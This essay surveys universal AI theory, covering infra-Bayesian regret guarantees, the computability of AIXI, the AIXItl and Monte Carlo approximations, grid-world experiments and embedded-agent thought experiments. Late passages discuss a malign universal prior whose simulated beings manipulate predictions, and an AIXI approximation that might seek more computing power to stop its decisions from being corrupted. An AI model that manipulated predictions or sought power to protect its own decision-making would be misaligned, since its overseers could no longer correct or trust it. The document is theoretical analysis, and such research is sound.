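Solomonoff's predictor can sometimes learn part of a sequence even when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose every second symbol is 1, while the others follow a pattern that no program can generate. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that the predictor still learns to expect the 1s. It was an open question whether it also learns the right probability when those symbols are instead 1 at random with some fixed probability.

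Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* theory aims to make such partial knowledge sufficient for an agent that acts. Its hypotheses are *laws*. An ordinary environment gives one probability distribution for what follows an action, while a law gives a convex set of permitted distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. It assumes that an adversary who knows its policy picks the one that is worst for the agent in the long run.

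A policy's value under a law is the lowest expected reward that the law permits. Its regret is the highest value any policy can achieve under that law, minus its own value. An agent learns a class of laws if its regret goes to zero under every law in the class as its discount factor approaches 1.

Suppose that under some law, the left arm of a bandit pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 1, and the right arm with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The right arm has the better worst case, an average of 0.6. If the actual bandit obeys this law, an agent that has learned the class will average at least about 0.6 in the long run, even if the probabilities change at every step in a way that no program could predict. But the guarantee is only a lower limit, so an agent that averages 0.6 satisfies it even if the left arm always pays.

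Laws for bandits form a learnable class. A simple learner pulls the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. In the example, if its favourite arm falls below 0.6, the right arm soon looks better and the learner switches. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. Traps remain a problem because an ordinary environment is a law with only one permitted distribution for each action, so no agent can learn μ₁ and μ₂ as laws either.

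### The hot stove

The survey, whose companion post appeared in February 2023, calls the current general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory. Its main criticism is that an agent can satisfy a worst-case guarantee and still behave foolishly in favorable conditions.

Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 5 from each bad observation and 1 from each bad action, and its actions do not influence the observations. Each of the agent's laws only limits the probability of a bad observation at each step. One policy takes the bad action as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. If the pattern never breaks, this policy needlessly loses 1 at every step.

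Even so, the policy has low regret under all of these laws. If a law permits a bad observation at every step, its worst-case loss is 5 per step. Alternating observations give this policy a loss of only 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 per step, so the adversary has no reason to produce them. If a law does not permit certainty, the alternation almost surely ends soon, and the policy then behaves well.

A richer class of laws removes some of these failures. For example, the observation could be bad exactly when the step number is not divisible by any perfect square larger than 1, which is true of about 61% of numbers. No environment with finitely many states generates this sequence, so a classical learner whose class contains only such environments may respond to it poorly.

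A simple law can still describe much of the sequence. The observation must be good at multiples of 4 or 9, and anything may happen at other steps. The adversary can then produce bad observations at two thirds of the steps, for an average cost of about 3.33. If the agent responded to the actual sequence with bad actions, its average cost would be about 5 × 0.61 + 1 = 4.04. Its regret under the law would be at least 0.7 per step, so an agent that has learned this law cannot respond that way.

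To illustrate the remaining problem, the survey uses the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent has no laws about the weather or about finding money, so it expects the worst from both. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If the gain from these surprises exceeds the loss from a burn, the agent can touch the stove and still do better than the worst case.

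One proposed remedy is a law that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. The average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck eventually violates the law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the law depends on the discount factor, and the class may no longer be learnable. For example, if the law is that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent can test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

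A reply to the survey objects that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, as early chemists did. A natural learning algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis favoured it. The survey's author answers that this agent has already been burned many times and should not disregard what it has learned because the weather is good.

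The replier conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, so the criticism of the guarantee stands even if sensible algorithms behave better than the bound requires. The replier suggested a stricter standard, under which the agent's policy must converge to one that stays optimal when a little noise enters the environment, but withdrew this version because two laws can both be true of the same world without any policy being optimal for both. The replier tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every hidden benefit.

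The survey did not cover rates of learning. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) derived upper and lower regret bounds for models that assign a convex set of distributions to each decision. The bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow as a power of time with an exponent below 1. Appel and Kosoy improved on the best earlier bounds in two special cases, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but did not consider whether the algorithms could run efficiently.

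| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to an advisor | The advisor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally; finitely many hypotheses, states and actions | Loss of value of order (1−γ)^(1/4), with few delegations | Large classes of environments; advisors who make fatal mistakes |
| Asking for help in unfamiliar states | Local generalization; the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class | Regret and questions of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), compared with the mentor | States with many dimensions; reliable detection of unfamiliar states |
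| Pessimism with a mentor | The class contains the true environment and enough variants of it | At least the mentor's value in the limit; a bound on the chance of causing a given new event | Rates of learning; computation; telling good novelties from bad ones |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | The world obeys a law in a learnable class | Nearly the best reward that the law makes certain | Traps; good use of favourable surprises; a class of laws both rich and manageable |

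## Computation: what AIXI leaves out and its approximations lose

To choose an action, AIXI needs the probabilities that ξ gives to future percepts. No program can calculate these exactly, so anyone who wants to use the theory has to approximate it. The approximation's usefulness depends on how far AIXI is from computable and which of its properties carry over to an agent that a computer can run.

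### How far AIXI is from computable

A program can approach some quantities that it can't calculate, such as the Kolmogorov complexity K of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. To estimate K, a program can run all short programs for a thousand steps and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string. It can then repeat this with two thousand steps, and so on. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. But no program can determine in general when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the string.

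A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. *On the Computability of AIXI* proposes limit computability as a test for any ideal of a perfect agent. No procedure on an ordinary computer gets reliably closer to an ideal that fails this test, so the paper describes such an ideal as useless for guiding practical research.

A program can compute the predictions of ξ in the limit. It can approximate ξ(percepts, given actions) from below. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates may move up as well as down, but they still converge.

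Estimates of the values of AIXI's actions can converge without its choice of action ever settling. Ties are one reason. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and successive estimates of their values are 0.48 and 0.49, then 0.495 and 0.493, then 0.497 and 0.498. An agent that chooses the action with the higher estimate may switch between them forever. Either action would do, but no finite calculation shows that the tie is exact.

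A small tolerance solves this. The agent keeps its current action unless another looks better by more than ε/2. Once all estimates are within ε/8 of the true values, each further switch raises the true value by more than ε/4. Values can't exceed 1, so the agent soon stops switching, and the action it settles on is within ε of the best.

The other obstacle arises when the agent has an infinite lifetime. AIXI's class contains environments that may stop producing percepts. Hutter's 2005 definition of value adds up rewards over longer and longer futures and takes the limit. If an environment stops after a million steps, the rewards from those steps don't count. To calculate this value, a program would have to determine which environments continue forever, which is harder than deciding whether a program halts. A recursive definition avoids the problem by counting each reward when it arrives.

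| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with the recursive definition | At most one level beyond limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite lifetime and the 2005 definition | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |

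A "level" is a step in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the power of the imaginary oracle a computer would need to solve them. The paper's bounds for the middle row leave open whether the exactly optimal agent is limit computable.

Planning can be difficult even when the agent knows its environment. In a Markov decision process, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states. But if the agent sees only part of the state and has an infinite horizon, no algorithm solves every case. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that in the wider class of environments that may stop, no algorithm can always find a policy even within ε of the best.

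### Every computable agent fails somewhere

If a problem is limit computable, an algorithm's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but an agent has to act now, on its current guess. An agent that does so is following a computable policy. Lattimore and Hutter proved (Theorem 8, part 2) that no computable policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

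Let π be any deterministic policy that a program can calculate. Define an environment μ that works out at each step what π would do, and then pays

reward = 1 if the agent's action differs from π's, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always departs from π receives 1 at every step, while π receives 0. The best value therefore exceeds π's value by 1 after every history, under any discount function. The environment is computable because it contains little more than the program for π, so its complexity exceeds that of π by at most a constant. Weakly optimal agents avoid this failure only because they are incomputable, so no environment in the class can calculate their actions.

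A similar environment shows that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. If some AIXI policy were computable, an environment could give no reward while the agent followed it, and a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's expected value would fall towards zero. But this environment assigns probability 1 to every percept the agent receives, so its weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ), and departing always has an expected value of at least w(μ). AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

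Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give the corresponding result for prediction. A predictor learns a sequence of zeros and ones if it makes no errors after some point. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of what the predictor predicts next. This sequence is computable and about as simple as the predictor, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

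It follows that a predictor which learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. Such predictors exist and need only slightly more than n bits. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, but not every moderately complex one. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Solomonoff's predictor has a one-line definition, but the bound doesn't apply to it because no program computes its predictions exactly.

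Randomness helps only a little. Legg and colleagues note that a sequence can always continue with the symbol to which a randomised predictor gives the lower probability, which leaves the predictor no better than a coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter stated their theorem for deterministic policies and left randomised ones open. The same idea of choosing the less likely option works against any agent whose action probabilities a program can calculate. With two actions, an environment that rewards only the less likely one keeps the agent's average reward at or below about 1/2, although 1 is achievable.

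There is also a limit on what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Suppose a formal system could prove that a particular program learns all sequences of up to a million bits. A short program could then search through all proofs for this one and print the predictor. The search program needs only the rules of the formal system and the number one million, so the predictor would have a short description. This contradicts the fact that a predictor that powerful has a complexity of at least about a million bits. Legg and colleagues estimate the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. They conclude that at some point work on very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

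Few natural environments are likely to resemble the hostile one in these results, which has to run the agent's own program at every step and so uses at least as much computation as the agent does. An agent may still learn every environment that needs much less computation than the agent does. For example, a predictor can run all programs of up to l bits, allow each of them time t per symbol, and follow the majority of those that have been right so far. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so if one of them generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most about l errors. But each prediction takes time on the order of t × 2^l.

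### A dilemma about approximation

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff's predictor can't give both of their replies to two objections. The first objection is that the predictor gives different forecasts on different universal machines, and defenders usually reply that the forecasts converge as data accumulate. The second is that the predictor is incomputable, and they reply that it has computable approximations.

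Any two universal priors converge because each dominates the other, so no sequence has positive probability under one and zero probability under the other. Computable approximations lack this property. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence. The proof builds the sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the distribution gives a probability of at most 1/2. The first 100 symbols together have a probability of at most about 2^−99, and this probability approaches zero as the sequence grows.

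If two approximations rule out different sequences, a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least one of them gives positive probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. This may happen with two machines or with two ways of approximating the same machine. Using more computation as data come in does not help, because the whole procedure, including its growing computation limit, is still one program.

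Admitting only approximations that agree on what is impossible would mean that all of them rule out some computable sequence in advance. This would defeat the purpose of Solomonoff's prior, which was to assume nothing beyond computability.

Neth considers the objection that an agent's real beliefs could be the incomputable prior, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. He answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. This seems right for any machine engineers might build, since its behaviour depends on the approximation and not on the incomputable prior it is meant to approximate.

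The dilemma removes the general argument that the choice of machine can't matter in the end. That argument never applied to AIXI's actions, because the dogmatic prior can affect an agent forever even without limits on computation. The dilemma doesn't show that approximations predict badly, since two good ones might agree on everything a person will ever observe.

### AIXItl and a game with hashes

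In 2000, Hutter proposed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a proof, of limited length, that their estimates never exceed their true value under ξ. At each step, it takes the action of the accepted program with the highest estimate.

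Hutter gave the time per step as on the order of t × 2^l. With t = 1,000 operations, a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 19 minutes per step for l = 60 and about 40 million years for l = 100. These figures exclude the search for proofs.

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, an informal online post, argues that the demand for proof is itself a weakness. It describes a game in which the player sees a 512-bit string h, presses button 0 or 1, and then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h. SHA-512 is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Button 1 pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing, whatever the strings are, so the player should always press 1.

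AIXI would probably learn this, although the post does not prove it. After many rounds, the best hypotheses choose s at random and calculate h from it, so they need only 256 random bits per round instead of 512. When a new h appears, AIXI can try all 10^77 possible values of s to check that at least one matches it.

AIXItl cannot check this, because it sees h before s and has no way to prove that a matching s exists. It therefore can't provably rely on the hypotheses that fitted all the earlier rounds. It can fall back on a hypothesis that treats the current h as a random string, but this hypothesis has to specify the number of the current round. Another hypothesis might specify the same number and add that the rewards are reversed in this round, and on some universal machines it could be the shorter of the two. The end of the round refutes it, but the same problem recurs in the next round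 with a new number, so AIXItl never settles the question through experience.

A commenter objected that the link between h and s does not affect the link between button and reward, so AIXItl should do no worse here than with random noise. The reply was that a string that really wasn't a hash would be evidence of a new game, and that AIXItl treats its failure to find a proof as such evidence.

The reply explains how past rounds could lose their relevance, but it doesn't establish that AIXItl would press the wrong button. Reversing the reward normally takes a few extra bits, so AIXItl would probably press 1 every time on most ordinary machines, though because of its prior rather than its experience. The example does show a gap in AIXI's theory. A person who has seen a thousand valid hashes expects the next string to be one too, without proof. AIXI's theory doesn't cover such guesses about mathematical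 facts, because an agent with unlimited computation never has to make them.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

Later researchers gave up proofs and universality to obtain agents that run. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They compare AIXI to minimax in decision theory, as a principle that defines the best behaviour given unlimited computation and can guide the design of practical algorithms. Their agent replaces AIXI's planning and learning with separate approximations.

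AIXI plans by considering every possible sequence of actions and percepts. With 2 actions and 16 percepts, there are 32 possibilities per step, or about 10^15 for a plan of ten steps. The Monte Carlo agent instead samples possible futures from its model. It samples actions that have done well so far more often, but still tries the others occasionally. Within each imagined future, it updates its beliefs as if the percepts were real, so it can value an action for the information it brings.

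For learning, the agent replaces the class of all programs with *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the last few bits of the history. The number of bits a tree uses can vary. For example, it may use only the last bit when that bit is a 1, but the last three when it is a 0. There are 5 binary trees that use at most two bits, 677 that use at most four and 458,330 that use at most five. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates a weighted average of all their predictions without listing the trees. Smaller trees have larger weights, which preserves a form of Occam's razor. The computation per bit grows only linearly with the maximum depth.

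Veness and colleagues report encouraging results in a variety of random and partly observable test environments. But a tree of limited depth can't use anything that happened before its window, such as the shopper noticing an hour ago that an item was missing. The agent also can't discover a rule that involves counting or arithmetic unless a tree happens to reproduce it. It uses AIXI's formula without the universal class that set AIXI apart from other Bayesian agents.

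They also prove a prediction bound that doesn't require the true environment to be in the class. For every model ρ in the class with prior weight w(ρ),

expected total squared error ≤ −ln w(ρ) + D(μ, ρ)

where D(μ, ρ) is the expected excess log loss of ρ compared with the true environment μ. Suppose some tree has a weight of 2^−50 and loses 0.001 nats per step. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 34.7 + 10 = 44.7. A good model is therefore enough for good prediction, even if no model is exactly right. Like Solomonoff's bound, this one covers only the actions the agent takes.

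### The grid-world experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) used AIXIjs to compare several agents that researchers had until then studied only in theory. Each agent had to find the reward dispenser in a small grid world, as in the later tests of Inq. It could see only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls.

Even this world was too large for a full Bayesian mixture. A 6 × 6 grid with two possible types of tile has 2^36, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. The experimenters therefore built prior knowledge into the model classes. In one, the agent was given the whole layout except for the location of the dispenser, which left only 100 hypotheses for a 10 × 10 grid. Another treated each tile as independent of the others, so the agent could learn the layout without listing every possible grid.

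The Bayesian agent did better with the second class. It knew less at the start, so it explored more and got stuck less often. With either class, it largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a 20 × 20 grid, it settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one, much as one would expect from Orseau's theorem.

Thompson sampling, which has the asymptotic guarantee that AIXI lacks, did worse than the Bayesian agent when both used the same number of samples for planning. It picked one possible location, walked there and waited, while the Bayesian agent kept moving through unexplored tiles. The gap narrowed when both had the same amount of time per action, because planning in a single sampled world takes less computation than planning in the whole mixture. The comparison depended on whether computation was measured in samples or time, and the theorems about these agents leave out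 computation.

Short planning horizons affected all the results. The agents usually looked six steps ahead, and with a discount factor of 0.99, those steps carry only about 6% of the total discount weight. The Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave rewards at random. Consistent rewards let the agent reject hypotheses so quickly that the few that remained often lay beyond its planning horizon.

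These experiments are old and are weak evidence about what larger systems can do. In later work, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* lets designers describe features of the history in formal logic, which widens the range of patterns an agent can use. AIQI, another later approach, uses no model of the environment, but its guarantee relies on an oracle that no computer has.

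### What the theory offers to people who build learning systems

The theory is best supported as a guide to prediction. If a predictor gives a sequence a probability of 2^−n, one can encode the sequence in about n bits, so reducing log loss and compressing data are the same task. This link is older than AIXI, but Solomonoff's bound also shows that, with the right prior, compression is enough to learn any computable pattern. The Monte Carlo agent's use of context-tree weighting shows that a method designed for compression can help an agent act.

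The theory also gives a reason to keep several hypotheses rather than one. Legg and colleagues compare a mixture with a predictor that uses only the most probable hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of w, the mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for the single hypothesis is 21/w. For a weight of 2^−20, the bounds are about 14 for the mixture and 22 million for the single hypothesis. In some examples the single hypothesis's error is in fact exponentially larger than the mixture's, though in many important cases it is far below its bound.

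The theory doesn't specify which structure to assume. The Monte Carlo agent worked because recent percepts were informative in its test environments, and the grid-world agents worked because their designers had built in knowledge of the grid. Regret bounds low enough to be useful also rely on structure, such as a small number of states. A universal prior includes all these structures among its hypotheses, but it gives no computationally feasible way to find the right one.

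Neither AIXI nor AIXItl explains how to allocate limited computation. AIXI's formula accounts for the value of information that an action may bring, but not for the computation needed to choose the action. AIXItl gives every program the same time at every step, including programs that have never been useful. An agent with limited computation has to decide which hypotheses to consider, how far ahead to plan, and when to stop thinking and act.

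Training a neural network to find the approximation might avoid both gaps. If engineers train a network to minimise log loss on the output of random programs, the ideal result is ξ itself, because no other predictor has a lower expected loss on sequences drawn from ξ. Most of the computation then happens during training, and the network needs no explicit list of programs afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* is optimistic about approximation in general. It calls existing algorithms impractical but takes them as a sign that universal intelligence is a matter of degree, and that more computation and data can increase it if the algorithms are right.

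Under Li and Teng's bound, a network with a low average loss may still make large errors in particular environments. If its expected extra loss compared with ξ is only η = 0.001, its error may be about 1,000 in an environment of 20 bits and about a million in one of 30 bits. The limits on computable predictors also apply to networks of any size. Suppose the training code and the seed of its random-number generator take up 100,000 bits. The trained network then has a complexity of at most about 100,000 bits, even if it has a trillion parameters, and there is a sequence of roughly that complexity that it predicts wrongly at every step. Generating that sequence requires running the network, though, so it's unlikely to turn up in practice. The average over ordinary tasks may matter more to an engineer than such cases, provided that the training data resemble those tasks.

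*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) questions whether an agent should aim to converge. It models the agent as a small part of a computation that also runs its environment. Such an agent always has less capacity than its world, so it may be unable to store the best fixed policy. It does better to keep adapting and to use its memory for whatever is currently relevant. AIXI never has to choose what to keep in memory, because it keeps every hypothesis for ever.

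Their work also shows that algorithmic complexity, from the older theory, remains useful. They use it to define *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. In their experiments, networks with nonlinear layers had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while purely linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. This is surprising because a purely linear network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. But the test problem was synthetic, and the agents sought interactivity instead of an external reward. An agent that stops learning scores badly on this measure almost by definition, so the experiments don't establish how much continual adaptation would help an agent with an ordinary task.

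## What AIXI's failures prove about other agents

Negative results about AIXI would matter outside the theory if they also applied to agents that people might build. One reason to expect this is that AIXI serves as an upper limit. If an agent with unlimited computing power fails when its own hardware is part of the world, for example, weaker agents should fail there too. But AIXI can also fail on a problem as simple as a two-armed bandit, where its hardware plays no role, so it is hard to attribute its failures to any one cause.

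### The argument from weak guarantees

Let X be a condition that someone blames for a failure of AIXI, such as the presence of a copy of the agent or the risk of damage to its computer. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure of AIXI under X is evidence about X only if AIXI would have succeeded without X.
2. In the class of all computable environments, AIXI has almost no guarantee of success, with or without X.
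3. Therefore, a failure of AIXI in that class is not evidence about X.

This argument is a reconstruction, since the literature does not seem to contain the whole of it in this form. Kosoy comes closest, arguing that any regret bound for a universal prior must be very weak even without traps. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward and concede that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are difficult to prove for universal agents.

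A two-armed bandit illustrates the first premise. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on an arm that gives a reward of 0.1 when the other gives 0.9. AIXI then loses 0.8 per step whether rewards arrive immediately or ten steps late, so its loss in the delayed version doesn't show that delays make bandits unlearnable, though someone who saw only that version might think so. A simple learner could handle the delay by pulling one arm once, then the other until it has seen a reward from each, and then staying with the better arm. If the second arm is the worse one, the learner loses about 9 in total.

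*Musings on Exploration* discusses Troll Bridge, a thought experiment in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it only to explore. One can adjust the experiment to defeat most methods of exploration, and the agent can't run randomised trials of its actions there. The post concludes that Troll Bridge is probably an unfair environment, in which nobody should expect optimal behaviour.

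The argument about AIXI has a gap, because its first premise is about what AIXI would do and its second is about what people can prove. An agent without a guarantee may still succeed, and in a small problem one can sometimes calculate how it would behave with and without X. The argument should therefore conclude only that the failure alone does not establish that X caused it.

The second premise also has an exception. AIXI has a strong guarantee for its predictions along its own course of action, so a failure of those predictions under X would be informative. Some theorems cover every agent, so they don't depend on a comparison with AIXI.

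### Which agents a result covers

The negative results about AIXI differ in how much they cover.

| Scope | Example | Consequence for other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | No agent has sublinear regret in both μ₁ and μ₂ | The limit applies to all of them |
| Every fixed prior | Orseau's proof that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal | Agents that maximise expected reward under a fixed universal prior share the limit, but agents with added exploration may not |
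| Some priors | Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior | A Bayes-optimal agent shares the flaw if its own prior has similar weights |
| One approximation | AIXItl's difficulty in the game with hashes | None without a further proof |

The proof about μ₁ and μ₂ doesn't depend on AIXI being a useful model of intelligence. But it can't show that learning is hopeless in any particular environment, because each environment has an optimal policy with no regret.

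The dogmatic prior result also applies to agents other than AIXI. Its proof needs only an agent that maximises expected reward and gives most of its weight to a hypothesis that punishes deviation, so even a program with two hypotheses can qualify. Whether a particular program has such weights depends on its design or training, which the theorem does not cover.

A result about an approximation may not apply to AIXI. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* presents the hash game as a problem that AIXI would probably solve. A commenter on *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Cole Wyeth's defence of the model, points out that extending a proof about one approximation to another requires more theorems. The commenter also claims that AIXI's incomputability puts a contradiction into every proof that relies on it. This is too strong, because mathematicians can reason consistently about objects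 that no program can calculate. A contradiction arises only if the proof also assumes that some program calculates them.

### What a low average implies

AIXI has the highest average value under its own prior. If someone proves that this average is at most c, then for every policy π

V(π, ξ) ≤ V(AIXI, ξ) ≤ c

A proof that AIXI does badly on average therefore shows that every other policy does no better on the same average. Suppose AIXI faces a lock with a 20-digit binary code, gives every code equal weight and has 1,000 steps, enough for 50 attempts. Its chance of opening the lock is at most 50 in 1,048,576, or about one in 21,000, and no other agent has a better chance under the same weights.

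This limit does not carry over to a single lock, which a policy that starts with the right code opens in 20 steps. In general, an environment ν contributes w(ν) × V(π, ν) to the average, so the ceiling implies only

V(π, ν) ≤ c / w(ν)

If c is 0.1 and ν has a weight of one in a million, the right-hand side is 100,000, so the bound rules nothing out, since no value can exceed 1. The environments in which π has a value of at least 0.9 still have a total weight of at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, but the actual environment may be one of them.

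The inequality also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. If the environment responds to the agent's program or to the heat of its processor, two agents that take the same actions may receive different rewards, and AIXI is then no longer the upper limit.

### A robot that can't rewrite its program

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this possibility to argue that AIXItl is not an ideal for agents inside their environment. In his first game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it can be sure that Rob will drop his cargo. It checks the first eight registers of Rob's memory for a short, simple program that drops the cargo and then waits, rather than simulating Rob.

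A few lines of hand-written code can win this game, but AIXItl never wins, however many times it plays. It controls only the register that holds Rob's next action, while the other registers hold AIXItl itself, so Rob can't pass the inspection.

The argument from weak guarantees does not affect this result, because no sequence of outputs could satisfy Omega, whatever AIXItl's prior, exploration or speed of learning. The same is true of any program that cannot change the registers Omega reads.

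One commenter replied that an agent with access to its own registers would probably do no better, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and soon replace itself with something useless. The hand-written program wins because its author knew the rules. It therefore shows that the reward is attainable, but not that any agent could learn to attain it.

Another commenter proposed making learning possible by running AIXItl on a virtual machine, where each of its outputs would be a complete program for Rob. After each program finished, the machine would restore AIXItl from a backup, so a bad program would do no lasting damage and AIXItl could try others. Rob can also read Omega's code, so he doesn't have to guess the protocol blindly. The proposal fails if the environment can destroy the backup, but it suggests that AIXItl's difficulty here comes more from its connection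 to the robot's body than from its method of learning.

In Soares's second game, Rob and Omega each receive 2 if both cooperate. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob receives 3 and Omega receives 0, but Rob can find the exploit only through a long calculation, which heats him up. If Omega defects, both receive 1. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects whenever he heats up. When Rob runs AIXItl, he goes through a vast number of programs at every step, so he is always hot and receives 1 instead of 2.

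This failure depends partly on Omega keeping to its rule. If Rob is hot in every round, his temperature is no evidence of what he will do. If he exploits in a fraction p of the rounds, Omega would receive 2 × (1 − p) on average by always cooperating, which exceeds 1 when p is less than one half. An Omega that considered this would ignore the thermometer, but one that kept to its rule would hold AIXItl to a payoff of 1.

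Soares still called AIXI a powerful model and concluded only that research on general intelligence is more than a search for better approximations of it. The register game supports that conclusion, because AIXItl's claimed superiority to all programs of the same length and speed does not cover programs that can rewrite themselves.

### The anvil problem

AIXI's hypotheses describe how percepts depend on actions, but none of them describes AIXI's choices as the output of a machine that might break. Critics therefore worry that if AIXI controlled a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to learn what would happen.

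AIXI can at least represent the end of its life as an environment that stops producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter give an example that also works with rewards between 0 and 1. A safe action gives 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the discount weights halve at each step, always playing safe has a value of 0.5 and always taking the risk has a value of 1/3, so an agent that knew these odds would play safe.

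The result depends on the scale of the rewards. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth −0.5 and the risky one worth 0, so the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter credit Martin and colleagues with an earlier study of suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

Part of the anvil problem is thus an ordinary trap, because no agent can learn by trial that an anvil destroys its computer and then use that knowledge. Evolution has given people pain, so they are not a clear counterexample. One commenter notes that people who feel no pain often injure themselves severely, despite having human intelligence.

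The remaining question is whether AIXI could recognise the danger from harmless evidence. A person who sees that an electrode in the brain changes behaviour can infer what an anvil would do. Wyeth found that whether AIXI can make the same inference depends on how it interprets the record of its own actions.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for standing still and 0 for jumping, and an electrode turns 20% of its decisions to stand still into jumps. A shield against the electrode reduces the reward by 0.1 per step. In the usual extension of AIXI to histories with altered actions, the agent treats the recorded jumps as its own choices. It learns that jumping gives no reward and plans to stand still. It expects 1 per step without the shield and 0.9 with it, so it declines the shield and averages 0.8.

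Wyeth's alternative agent works out what it would have chosen at each earlier step and treats any difference from the action taken as an effect of the environment. It can then learn that a decision to stand still goes unrewarded 20% of the time, and it accepts the shield. Wyeth proved that if a rule f alters this agent's actions in environment μ, the agent receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI would in an environment that combines μ with f. After engineers tamper with it harmlessly, such an agent might infer that an anvil would corrupt all its later decisions.

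The theorem shows that the altered agent does as well as AIXI in the combined environment, but AIXI may not do very well there. An unlucky prior could still give little weight to the hypothesis that tampering matters. The agent also has to reconstruct its past decisions exactly, which no computer can do. An approximation that gained computing power might regard its earlier, cruder decisions as corrupted and seek still more power to prevent such corruption. Wyeth could not prove whether it would.

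### Simulators in the prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign. The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so it might favour a short program that simulates a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If these beings worked out that people elsewhere rely on the universal prior, they might try to influence those people's predictions. They could run simulations that match what the people observe until an important moment and then diverge.

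Wyeth at first objected that nobody had proved any of this, and that simulators with different aims would interfere at different times and in different directions. A commenter answered by comparing program lengths. A program for the real world has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the observer's location. A program for a simulated copy can use the same laws, with other starting conditions and a location inside the simulation. It doesn't have to describe the simulators, because they evolve from the starting conditions. So a copy may be about as simple as the original, and a single civilisation might run a trillion copies.

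Wyeth now finds the argument plausible but thinks it is a needlessly complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration. The difference between prediction and action supports this view.

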